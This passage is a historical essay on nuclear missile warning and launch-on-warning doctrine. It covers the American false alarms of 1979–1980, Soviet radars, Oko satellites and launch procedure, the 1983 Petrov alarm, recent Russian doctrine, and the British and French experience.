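Other accounts time the episode differently. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to become confident there was no attack. Brown's figure may mark a different moment, since he was timing the conference. A headline on a National Security Archive page says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but both of the other accounts contradict this.

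Accounts disagree more seriously about whether nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. He wanted to reassure the president, but his memorandum also admitted several mistakes, and an alert across Strategic Air Command would have been hard to hide. Missile crews may well have received the warning, as Forden and colleagues describe, without being ordered to change their alert level. The popular account of bomber crews boarding their planes probably describes events from the following June.

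### 3 and 6 June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The public version of Hart and Goldwater's report gives the order of the events that followed, but not their exact times.

Strategic Air Command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Shortly after the first indication, the duty controller sent all the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When the display cleared, he told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board. The display then showed ICBMs, and a little later the Pentagon's command centre received its own indications of submarine missiles.

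The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference. By then all the command posts were convinced that the data were wrong, but he went on to call a threat assessment conference so that everyone would know there was no threat. That set off further procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready to fly. It took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was happening. Strategic Air Command ended its alert one minute after the conference closed.

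Officers disbelieved the display because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

The fault was in a chip in the device that formatted NORAD's warning messages. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

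On the afternoon of 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning came back. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), Odom's note to Brzezinski that day, records that some bomber crews started their engines again. This time the officers did not need a threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post did not move.

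### The call to Brzezinski

In the best-known story about these alarms, Brzezinski answered the telephone in the middle of the night and heard that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Just before he was due to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. In 2001, Burr dated the incident to 1980 and blamed it on a military exercise tape that someone had put into a warning computer.

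That account merges two incidents. Simulated attack data caused the alarm of November 1979, and a faulty chip caused the one in June 1980. Even for 1979, Brown's memorandum mentions a test scenario but no tape. He prevented a repeat by forbidding staff to connect the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone.

Historians also disagree about the date of the call. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts it on 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, puts it on 3 June 1980. June is more likely. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits a call at about three. The figure of 2,200 missiles also fits June, because a fault that replaced zeros with 2s could easily produce it, whereas the screens in November had shown 1,400. Odom, who is supposed to have made the call, was certainly on the line during the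 June conference. He wrote, "I monitored the call last night – eerie."

In the version from a memoir by Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski, Odom first reported 250 missiles, but the fault that Hart and Goldwater describe could not have produced the digit 5. The story is second-hand, and no official account of the alarm mentions the call. If the call happened, Brzezinski spent the time waiting for confirmation, and Carter heard nothing while the alarm lasted. Carter read a fact sheet about the incident on the morning of 5 June and had two questions, which Brzezinski (1980) passed to the Defense Department.

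### How much credit the sensors deserve

Forden and colleagues concluded that the most important function of the DSP satellites had been to show leaders that missiles had not been launched. The false alarm of November 1979 supports this conclusion. A blank radar screen can't rule out an ICBM attack during its first fifteen minutes, because the warheads are still below the horizon. A working satellite that detects nothing is good evidence against a mass launch after only two or three minutes. Without satellites, officers could have doubted the ICBMs on NORAD's display, but they could not have ruled them out in under six minutes.

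But the warning system had also created both alarms. Satellites and radars produced more data than people could combine by hand, so NORAD depended on computers, and the computers failed. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that equipment faults sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. So the sensors helped deliberation partly by correcting mistakes that the rest of the system had introduced.

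Hart and Goldwater were sure the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both assessments could be right, because bomber crews did react too early but nobody came near ordering an attack.

The senators were less confident that officers would not dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. The officers had recognised the false data quickly, but there was "an air of confusion" afterwards while they looked for the source, and a real attack might have arrived during that time. Officers who have dismissed a series of false warnings could also be slow to accept a real one, which would leave the president less time to decide.

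Several of the repairs added checks. NORAD changed the test message so it no longer looked like a warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors. With this change, the Air Force knowingly gave up a little warning time to avoid acting on a false alarm.

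### The bomber as a contrasting case

On 3 June the duty controller sent crews to their bombers because of a display that nobody else could confirm, and without asking the president. Hart and Goldwater called this "prudent". The order was easy to undo, and even if the bombers had taken off, they would have needed further orders before attacking anything.

Early warning helps a bomber force without hurrying the president. Strategic Air Command's alert bombers needed eleven minutes to get away, so its commander had to order take-off by about minute nineteen of a thirty-minute ICBM flight. He would have had four minutes to decide with radar alone and seventeen with a satellite, enough to start the engines on the satellite's report and wait for the radar before taking off. The president could then decide about retaliation during the hours the bombers took to reach the Soviet Union.

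Submarine missiles aimed at the bomber bases would have cut these times sharply, so the crews kept rehearsing fast starts. A mass take-off could also have frightened Soviet commanders who detected it. And because bombers took hours to arrive, they were little use against the "time-urgent" targets that the Air Force wanted to hit. Even so, the same warning left more time to deliberate with bombers than with missiles, because launching bombers early did not commit the president to an attack.

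### Where the minutes went

The measured times give a rough timeline for an attack by ICBMs alone. If the flight takes thirty minutes and, using RAND's figure, it takes seven minutes to get from decision to safety, the president has to decide by minute twenty-three.

| Minutes after the Soviet launch | With radar only | With radar and satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | No warning | The satellite detects the launch |
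| 2–15 | No warning | Officers check the satellite's report and can bring in the president |
| 15–23 | Officers assess the radar warning and the president decides | Radar confirms the attack and the president decides |
| 23–30 | Staff send the order, crews launch and missiles climb | The same |

Waiting for the radars would leave the president eight minutes at most, with or without the satellites. The satellites would make those eight minutes more useful, because the officers would already have assembled the conference, but verification would have taken all thirteen extra minutes.

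A president willing to start deciding on the satellite's report alone would have more time. In the false alarms whose lengths are known, officers took five to eight minutes to decide whether the attack was real. If they took as long over a real attack, the president would have another five to eight minutes before the radars reported. Verification would then take about half of the extra time and leave the president the rest. This probably overestimates the president's share, since dismissing a false alarm is easier than becoming sure of a real attack.

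Burr thought Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide. He did not explain the figure, but a conference of one to five minutes would leave that much of the eight confirmed minutes. The figure would also fit some submarine attacks, although in the 1981 scenario the president had no time to decide.

If Blair was right about the crews, the launch drill used none of the extra minutes the satellites provided. Procedure did take some time from the conferences, as when the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after the all-clear, but the released accounts are not detailed enough to calculate how much.

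Wainstein and colleagues expected leaders to use the better information to choose among the options in the war plan. A president might strike only the forces that threatened the United States, or add other military targets or cities, and might hold back from attacking Moscow or Beijing. But to match the reply to the attack, a president would have had to wait for the radars to show more clearly where the warheads were heading. The president would then have had to choose among the options in the last eight minutes, while also deciding whether to launch at all. The Pentagon's analysts had objected in 1978 to making any president decide that quickly.

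## Did the Soviet Union adopt launch on warning?

Soviet leaders had less warning of a missile attack than an American president did, and historians still disagree about how they planned to use it. Western writers commonly assume that both sides were ready to launch on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), for instance, says that both the United States and Russia keep hundreds of weapons on alert so that they can launch them before attacking missiles land. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning.

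Pavel Podvig, a Russian physicist who studies his country's nuclear forces, argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that Soviet leaders considered launch on warning but rejected it. He says they planned to hold their missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. The National Security Archive knows of no definitive information on whether the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning.

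### Radars on home soil

The Soviet Union began building early warning radars in 1963 or 1964. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, dates the first working system to August 1970, nearly ten years after the BMEWS radar at Thule began operating. It had two radars, at Olenegorsk in the far north-west and Skrunda in Latvia, and a command centre near Moscow. The radars could detect missiles coming from the United States or from submarines in the Norwegian and North Seas, but Podvig thinks their main job was to alert the missile defences around Moscow. A Soviet general, Yuri Votintsev, later wrote that the system did not work fully until 1976.

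More radars entered service in 1976 and 1979, extending coverage to the North Atlantic, the eastern Mediterranean and parts of the Pacific and Indian oceans. Two much larger ones, at Pechora in the north and Gabala in Azerbaijan, followed in 1984 and 1985, five years late. A gap remained in the north-east. The Soviet Union tried to close it with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. In 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and promised to demolish the radar. Podvig doubts that the gap mattered much, since the only American missiles that could fly through it, those on submarines in the Pacific, were not accurate enough for a disarming strike.

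### The Oko satellites

In 1972 Soviet engineers drafted a plan to link the radars with satellites that would detect missiles soon after launch. The first satellite of the series, known as US-K or Oko ("eye"), went up that September. The Oko satellites looked past the edge of the Earth, rather than straight down like the American DSP satellites, so that a missile's exhaust would stand out against cold space instead of sunlit cloud.

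This works only while the satellite is low in the sky as seen from the missile. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, derives the highest usable angle, α, from

**cos α = (R + height of the cloud tops) / (R + height at which the engines burn out)**

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres. If the clouds reach 10 kilometres and the engines stop at 200, the angle is about 14 degrees. From any higher in the sky, the satellite would see the missile against the clouds. Each satellite followed a long, looping orbit that kept it within this limit for about six hours a day. Four satellites could therefore just maintain a continuous watch on the American missile fields. The full design had nine, so that several would be watching at once and sunlight was unlikely to blind them all.

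The satellites could not detect launches from submarines. The Soviet Union accepted this because it did not regard submarine missiles alone as a serious threat to its strategic forces. It avoided the geostationary orbit that DSP used partly because a satellite positioned to look down on the United States would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory.

For most of the 1970s the system barely worked. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven lasted more than 100 days. Each carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 satellites destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military accepted the system for limited service in 1978, although it never had more than two working satellites that year. Until early 1981 the satellites could not see the American missile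 bases from their orbits. Seven satellites were working by the middle of 1982, and the military formally put the system into service that year, more than a decade after DSP began watching Soviet launches. A second generation, meant to cover the oceans as well, began flying in 1991.

### Ten minutes or thirty?

The Soviet Union had all its warning radars on its own territory, while the United States also had radars in Greenland and England. In 1994 Podvig estimated that radars on a country's own territory give about ten minutes' warning of an ICBM attack, while the forward American radars could give up to twenty. If Soviet missiles needed the seven minutes that RAND estimated for Minuteman, ten minutes' warning would have left about three minutes to check the alarm, assemble the leadership and decide.

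In principle, the satellites changed this completely, because they could report an ICBM launch nearly thirty minutes before impact. Podvig nevertheless argues that they did not significantly lengthen decision time. His argument holds for leaders who insist on radar confirmation, since they would have to wait until the last ten minutes anyway, but leaders willing to act on the satellites alone would have had about twenty minutes. Geography therefore made launch on warning very risky after 1982, but not impossible. Podvig himself wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union acquired the capability in 1982, when the satellites became part of the command system.

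Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that the satellites would detect a launch only about a minute before the radars. That figure can't be right for an ICBM launched from the American interior, because a radar on Soviet soil would not detect the missile until roughly two-thirds of its flight was over.

A submarine attack would have left less time. A missile fired from the North Atlantic could reach Moscow in 17 to 22 minutes, and the Oko satellites would not have detected the launch.

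### The "small civil war"

Until the late 1960s the Soviet Union had no settled strategy for using its missiles. The military kept the warheads for its early ICBMs in storage, and leaders expected a long crisis to give them time to prepare. Podvig thinks that some plans of the period may have allowed for a pre-emptive attack. Later missiles could stand ready in silos with their warheads installed. Rival design bureaus, each with a different theory of how the country should use its missiles, fought over which ones to build next in a dispute that became known as the "small civil war".

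The Soviet government appointed a high-level commission to settle the question of nuclear strategy. According to Podvig, the commission considered several options and recommended a "deep second strike", meaning that the country would ride out an attack before retaliating. This strategy would require hardened silos, missiles with several warheads each, and a command system that could still send orders after nuclear explosions. Launch on warning also came up in the review, but the leadership rejected it.

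Soviet planners had good reasons to think they could wait before launching. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, and the retaliation the Soviets planned was fairly modest. One document in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who worked on defence, assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack. Those launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The American Air Force had wanted Minuteman to hit 600, all of them urgent. Planners are under far less pressure to launch early when they need to destroy only 80 targets and the timing matters little.

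Podvig acknowledges that American officials saw the Soviet missile build-up of the 1970s as an attempt to acquire a first-strike capability, but he argues that the Soviet Union had neither the means nor a plan to disarm the United States.

### From the alarm to the launch order

Much of this account comes from Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Military Industrial Commission, the body that oversaw Soviet weapons programmes, since the 1960s. For the launch procedure Podvig also relies on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had specialised in nuclear command. Podvig reconstructs the steps as follows:

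1. The warning system raised an alarm and graded it, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". The alarm went up through the early warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, the central military headquarters. The gravest alarms may have gone there automatically while lower command posts were still evaluating them.
2. The General Staff's duty officer validated the alarm and called the leadership into a conference on a dedicated network. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
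3. If they agreed, they used portable terminals, often called nuclear suitcases, to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command made a launch possible but did not order one.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, which would normally be the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
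5. The leaders then decided whether to order a launch. They could choose not to. Khromov thought they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

Only the fourth step is in dispute. Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, reproduces two of Khromov's handwritten notes in a copy of Podvig's book on Soviet nuclear forces. In one, Khromov wrote that the time between detection and the first impact was for deciding on a response and preparing it. The order itself, he wrote, "can be issued only after first nuclear explosions" on the territory of the country under attack.

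If Khromov was right, Soviet leaders would have used their minutes of warning much as Strategic Air Command used its own to save the bombers. They could send the preliminary command on a doubtful alarm because it did not commit them to anything. Podvig therefore thinks the threshold for sending it was fairly low.

Khromov told Podvig that the designers also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. Ryabikhin describes a similar rule in today's Russia, where three officials have terminals and the missile forces need a code from at least two of them.

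### Perimeter

If a government waits for the first explosion before it retaliates, that explosion may be over its capital. Soviet engineers therefore built backup command posts and a communications system called Perimeter. Perimeter used missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, these missiles could send the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every command post in between.

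The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch. Its officers first had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded and that they had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom those officers had after that.

Western writers often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would retaliate by itself. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed something close to this, a system that would switch to automatic launch during a crisis. Moscow would have told Washington, to discourage an attack on the Soviet leadership. According to Podvig, the idea never had enough support among the leaders, and the system always required someone in the chain of command to judge the situation.

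Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry, says Perimeter entered service in 1986. He adds that the commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. He also repeats a report that the system's central software uses artificial intelligence, but he calls this unconfirmed, and it should carry little weight.

### Launching from under attack

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing for a faster response, in which leaders would still wait for explosions but not for the end of the attack. Khromov described this as harder to achieve than riding out the attack. Riding out the attack remained the primary option, partly because it gave leaders more time to decide.

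The missiles now had to take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Engineers hardened the R-36M2 (a late version of the heavy missile NATO called the SS-18) from its electronics to its body. Its black coating apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said this programme cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. Podvig told the National Security Archive that Soviet ICBMs could launch within two and a half to three minutes after withstanding a nuclear strike. This allowed for a 90-second pause and a 60-second launch cycle.

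The cost of hardening missiles to fly through nuclear blasts is good evidence that the Soviet military expected to launch after the first explosions. A government that planned to launch all its silo-based missiles before then would have had less reason to pay for hardening. The evidence is not conclusive, because hardening would also have helped missiles launched on warning get through a pindown attack.

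Even on Podvig's account, better warning accompanied a quicker launch posture. He writes that early warning became more important in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the Soviet Union began moving towards launch from under attack. Under that posture, leaders have only the time between the first explosions and the destruction of the silos to order a launch.

### The case that Moscow did adopt it

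The earliest evidence on the other side comes from a 1969 conversation between Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's staff. Sonnenfeldt was worried about the SS-9's threat to the Minuteman silos. Arbatov told him there was little to worry about, because neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack. Each would "simply empty out its silos by launching a counter-strike at once". Sonnenfeldt doubted that this was existing doctrine.

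He was probably right to doubt Arbatov's claim. Arbatov was an academic expert, and he was trying to persuade an American official that a Soviet missile was harmless. The first two Soviet warning radars had not yet entered service, so the Soviet Union could hardly have relied on them.

Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator at the arms talks, made a similar remark in April 1970. During a discussion of multiple warheads, he said that new warning systems would let governments empty their silos before the enemy struck. A few weeks later his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, said he thought it would be very dangerous to fire on such warnings, and asked whether governments should plan to act on "the possibly fallible reading of signals" from these systems.

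The question annoyed General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer in the Soviet delegation. He told the American general Royal Allison that a military man like him should know the answer. Ogarkov later suggested that American military manuals assumed a launch-on-warning posture.

The American report of these exchanges is probably accurate about what the men said, but neither said that the Soviet Union had adopted launch on warning. Semenov was talking about what sensors would make possible, and Ogarkov about what he believed American policy to be. Both spoke at about the time of the "small civil war", so they may have been describing an option still under discussion in Moscow.

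During the Carter years, the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes, even from normal readiness. Earlier estimates had held that only a small part of the force could launch that quickly, because a missile's gyroscopes must already be spinning. Brzezinski told Carter that the new information was consistent with Soviet efforts to improve early warning.

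The Archive thinks the intelligence may well have been correct, but the Soviet Union may not have deployed missiles with continuously spinning gyroscopes until the early 1980s. The ability to launch in three minutes is equally useful for pre-emption, launch on warning and launch from under attack. Odom, who brought the report to Brzezinski, was most troubled by how little notice the United States might have of Soviet preparations. The Soviet Union also had no satellites watching American missile fields at the time, so even with missiles that could launch quickly, it would have relied on ten minutes of radar warning.

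Blair thought that launch on warning became central only as Soviet warning systems improved, so his view does not depend on what Arbatov or Semenov said. He knew American launch crews from experience, but for Soviet practice he relied on what others told him. Some Russian military men, including Dvorkin, have written similarly. In 2015 American and Russian generals jointly urged both countries to give up launch on warning, calling it "a relic of Cold War strategy", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2015). The generals assumed that Russia had such a posture, but their appeal doesn't show what Soviet commanders would have done in 1983.

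### How far apart are the two accounts?

For the 1970s, Blair and Podvig can both be largely right. The Archive's summary of Soviet thinking, based partly on interviews with former Soviet officials, supports Podvig's view that the Soviet Union did not adopt launch on warning early. Planners considered it in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but top officials thought their warning systems were not effective enough. They also liked riding out an attack because it gave them time to decide how to retaliate. The interviewed officials spoke years later and may have wanted to make Soviet policy sound cautious, but their account fits the poor state of the radars and satellites.

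If poor sensors are the only obstacle to launch on warning, better sensors should remove it, as planners at Strategic Air Command hoped in 1968. Blair's account of the Soviet case follows that pattern. Podvig adds that the Soviet Union did not need to launch early, because enough of its missiles would survive to destroy the targets it cared about. On that view, the Oko satellites gave Soviet leaders little reason to reconsider their rejection of launch on warning.

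Podvig has not always written this way. In 1994 he called launch on warning a significant part of both countries' strategies. In a 2005 memo on taking missiles off alert, he still wrote of a Russian launch-on-warning posture, though he thought the American one might be the bigger problem. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig 2006) treated a launch on a false alarm as a serious risk for both countries. He has since explained that his early work borrowed American terms, and that Khromov pointed out the difference in his notes. Khromov's term for what English writers call launch on warning would be *vstrechnyy udar*, and he said the Soviet Union never relied on it.

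Much here depends on Khromov's word. He was well placed to know what the designers of the missiles and command system intended, but less so to know what the General Staff would have advised in a crisis. He had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, since he wrote his notes as private corrections to a book, and Podvig does not remember finding anything in Kataev's papers that contradicts him.

Yarynich is an independent witness, and Podvig cites him for the rule that leaders would wait for explosions. But Podvig's "preliminary command" combines two steps that Yarynich described separately, a permission and a "direct command". A defender of Blair's view could reasonably ask whether a direct command sent before any explosion was only a preparatory step.

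Podvig also accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed a true launch on warning. A reader of his website asked whether anything would have stopped a general secretary who wanted to launch at once. Podvig answered that nobody could skip the preliminary command. But once the leaders had sent it, only the rule that they should wait seems to have kept them from giving the launch order.

The evidence favours Podvig's account of the formal procedure, at least until the early 1980s. It is much weaker on whether frightened leaders would have followed that procedure when their radars showed hundreds of warheads ten minutes away. In the terms used for the American case, the Soviet Union probably had the capability to launch on warning from 1982 but probably did not rely on it. Whether its war plans contained a launch-on-warning option is unknown.

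### The false alarm of September 1983

The dispute affects how dangerous the best-known Soviet false alarm seems. On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the satellite control centre south-west of Moscow reported the launch of an American missile. A few minutes later it reported several more, and the warning changed to "missile attack". The crew checked their equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellites also sent a visual picture, and the operators could see no missiles in it. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false.

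Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, and that an American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The Oko satellites' sideways view was supposed to avoid the problem of sunlight reflected from clouds.

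In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. That is at least conceivable if the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning. A false alarm that higher officers believed could have led to a launch, although the radars would have shown nothing in the last ten minutes. If Podvig is right, the worst likely result was a preliminary command, after which Soviet forces would have waited for explosions and detected none.

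Podvig does not think events would have gone even that far. The first alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed it up the same chain. False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were preparing to act on this one. He believes they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov.

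An earlier incident supports him. On 13 January 1978, during a visit by a senior party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. It showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary warheads would have landed. A country that planned to launch on warning would have been close to its deadline by then, yet nobody had begun the launch procedure. NORAD made a very similar mistake in November 1979.

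The most famous later alarm came in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear terminal to consult the military. Podvig doubts this, and some evidence suggests that aides only demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin afterward. In this case too, the standard procedure would have allowed the leadership to do no more than send the preliminary command.

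The Soviets were cautious partly because officers expected the warning system to make mistakes and so looked for other evidence. According to Ryabikhin, the Oko system later lost the visual channel that had helped Petrov. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written the decision algorithm, while operators had less training and could be swayed by emotion. Operators could still use a separate channel to report that they thought an automatic warning was wrong.

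### The doctrines of 2020 and 2024

After the Soviet Union broke up, its warning system decayed. Russia lost the radars at Skrunda because Latvia became independent, and in May 2001 a fire at the satellite control centre cut off all four satellites then in use. In his 2002 history, Podvig thought Russia was unlikely to restore the system enough to support launch on warning. He did not find this very alarming, because the military knew the system's limits and would not base an irreversible decision on it. His 2005 memo argued that repairing Russian early warning would probably increase the risk of an accidental launch, since leaders are more likely to launch on sensors they trust. This reasoning is close to the idea of absorption through posture.

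Russia did rebuild much of the system, and its leaders began to speak differently. In October 2018 President Vladimir Putin described how Russia would respond to a missile attack in terms that, according to the National Security Archive, strongly suggest a launch-on-warning posture. Podvig agreed that Putin's scenario looked like launch on warning but advised taking it "with a pinch of salt".

Official policy then also changed. In its military doctrines of 2010 and 2014, Russia had reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or if conventional aggression threatened the existence of the state. In June 2020 it added another condition, the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In November 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other "air and space attack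 means". The 2024 text does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear.

These documents openly allow Russia to launch on sensor data alone, but they do not show that its commanders plan to. Podvig suggests that Moscow may want to make an attacker less certain of the outcome, as Ford's advisers did in 1975. He expects the basic procedure to be unchanged, because Russia's radars are still on or near its own territory and its forces can still retaliate after an attack. He concedes that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. Leaders facing an alarm like the one in 1983 would then have to decide before any explosion could show whether it was real.

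## What did other states with missile warning do?

Britain has had a BMEWS radar since the early 1960s but did not adopt launch on warning, which suggests that missile warning does not lead to it by itself. Britain used the warning to get bombers into the air and later put its nuclear missiles on submarines. France had missiles in silos but few known means of detecting an attack. China now has warning satellites, radars and silos, and the Pentagon believes it is preparing to adopt launch on warning.

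### Britain: a few minutes for the bombers

Before the station at Fylingdales in Yorkshire opened, the British government knew it would give less warning than the American radars. The air secretary, Ward, told Parliament that the warning "might be as little as four minutes" but could be a good deal longer (Hansard, *Missiles Early Warning System Fylingdales*). The newsreel script in Learning on Screen's *Scramble in Two Minutes* gave cinema audiences a figure of 12 to 15 minutes, said to be enough for all the bombers to get clear. Subterranea Britannica, a society that studies underground sites, puts the expected warning at three minutes.

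Official calculations from March 1960 explain most of the spread. According to Tregenza's *How capable was the V-Bomber Force militarily of delivering Britain's nuclear deterrent*, a missile fired from 650 nautical miles away would take 8.5 minutes to arrive, and one fired from 1,000 miles away would take 11.3. Radar in Britain would detect either missile about two and a half minutes after launch, at a height of 50 to 60 miles. That left six minutes of warning for the nearer missile and nine for the farther one, but only three if the farther one flew a low trajectory.

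Satellites could add very little to Britain's warning time. A Soviet missile aimed at Britain rose into radar view almost at once, so the warning was short because the flight was short. A missile aimed at the United States spent up to half its flight below the radar's horizon. Tregenza credits MIDAS with raising the average British warning from four and a half minutes to six. MIDAS never entered regular service, but even on paper the gain was only ninety seconds, compared with the roughly thirteen minutes that the later DSP satellites gave the United States.

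Ward said the main purpose of Fylingdales was to make the deterrent more effective. In the 1960s the deterrent was the V-bombers, the Valiants, Vulcans and Victors that carried British nuclear weapons. To speed up their take-off, the Royal Air Force built platforms that led straight on to the runway, housed crews in caravans beside their aircraft, and found ways to start all four engines at once. The newsreel showed four Vulcans taking off in just over two minutes, and Tregenza says alert crews could do it in ninety seconds.

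But crews did not normally wait in their cockpits. From 1 February 1962 each squadron kept one armed bomber and its crew at fifteen minutes' readiness, according to *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. That was longer than any warning time calculated in 1960. Yellow Sun (2008), an anonymous contributor to a pilots' forum, describes two higher states of readiness in *V Force Scramble!*. At five minutes' readiness the crew sat in the aircraft, which they could do for hours, and at two minutes the engines were running. Tregenza argues that about twenty bombers could have escaped even a surprise attack, but they could have done so only if their crews were already on board.

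So the bombers' survival depended on strategic warning, which would give commanders time to raise the alert. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected at least 24 hours' notice of a heavy attack. But in 1960 the minister of aviation pointed out that dispersing the bombers to 36 airfields would take 24 to 48 hours, and that until then six Soviet rockets could probably destroy the whole force on its main bases. He thought that about 250 rockets could destroy 80 percent of the force even if it had dispersed and was at very high readiness. Defence officials replied that the Soviet Union could not fire on that scale without provoking American retaliation. In a no-notice exercise in August 1963, 19 of 65 bombers were armed and ready within two hours, and 64 within eight.

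In 1969 submarines carrying Polaris missiles took over Britain's nuclear role from bombers. Since an attacker could not aim at missiles hidden at sea, the British government could wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate, as long as someone survived to give the order or had already given instructions. The bombers' other weakness was that improved Soviet air defences might have shot many of them down.

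Fylingdales still operates, now with a three-faced phased-array radar, according to Yorkshire CND's *Fylingdales*, a page by an anti-nuclear campaign group. Subterranea Britannica says the first warning would more likely come from a satellite. For more than half a century Britain has had missile warning but no missiles that it would need to launch on warning. This is good evidence that warning alone is not enough to produce a policy of launch on warning. It is a limited test, though, because a government with three to nine minutes could hardly have checked an alarm, made a decision and launched in time.

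### France: fast missiles and little known warning

*55 ans Alerte Nucleaire* (2020), a history by ANFAS, the association of the French strategic air forces, dates France's first nuclear alert to October 1964, when a Mirage IV bomber stood ready to take off within five minutes. Once the force was complete, each of its nine squadrons kept one armed bomber on alert. Bombers that had taken off would turn back if no attack order arrived within an hour and a half, much like the American bombers under Positive Control.

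French commanders also raised readiness in response to political events. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, crews sat in their aircraft for several hours and then stood at fifteen minutes' notice for several days, although no radar had detected an attack.

In August 1971 France put its first silo missiles on alert on the Albion plateau in Provence. Two posts at least 450 metres inside the mountains controlled the eighteen silos. Crews could react in three minutes and twenty seconds, or in one minute on the highest alert. Minuteman crews were about as fast, if Blair remembered correctly.

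France is not known to have had its own counterpart to BMEWS or DSP in those years. It is also unclear how much warning it could have expected from the Americans, since it had left NATO's integrated command in 1966. French crews were drilled to fire within minutes of an order, but this is weak evidence of launch on warning because the president might have had no sensor report on which to base the order.

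One passage in the association's history does hint at an early launch. Engineers placed the silos at least three kilometres apart so that an attacker would have to target each one separately, which would reveal the attacker's intentions and provoke a "riposte instantanée", an instant reply. It is unclear whether the reply would come before or after the first explosion. Since France seems to have had so little warning, the silos probably served as a tripwire: a small or ambiguous attack could not destroy them, and the submarines could answer a large one. According to *Air Base 200 Apt–Saint-Christol*, an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the air force had used a similar argument against the navy, saying that one torpedo could sink a submarine but destroying the silo force would take at least one nuclear warhead for each missile.

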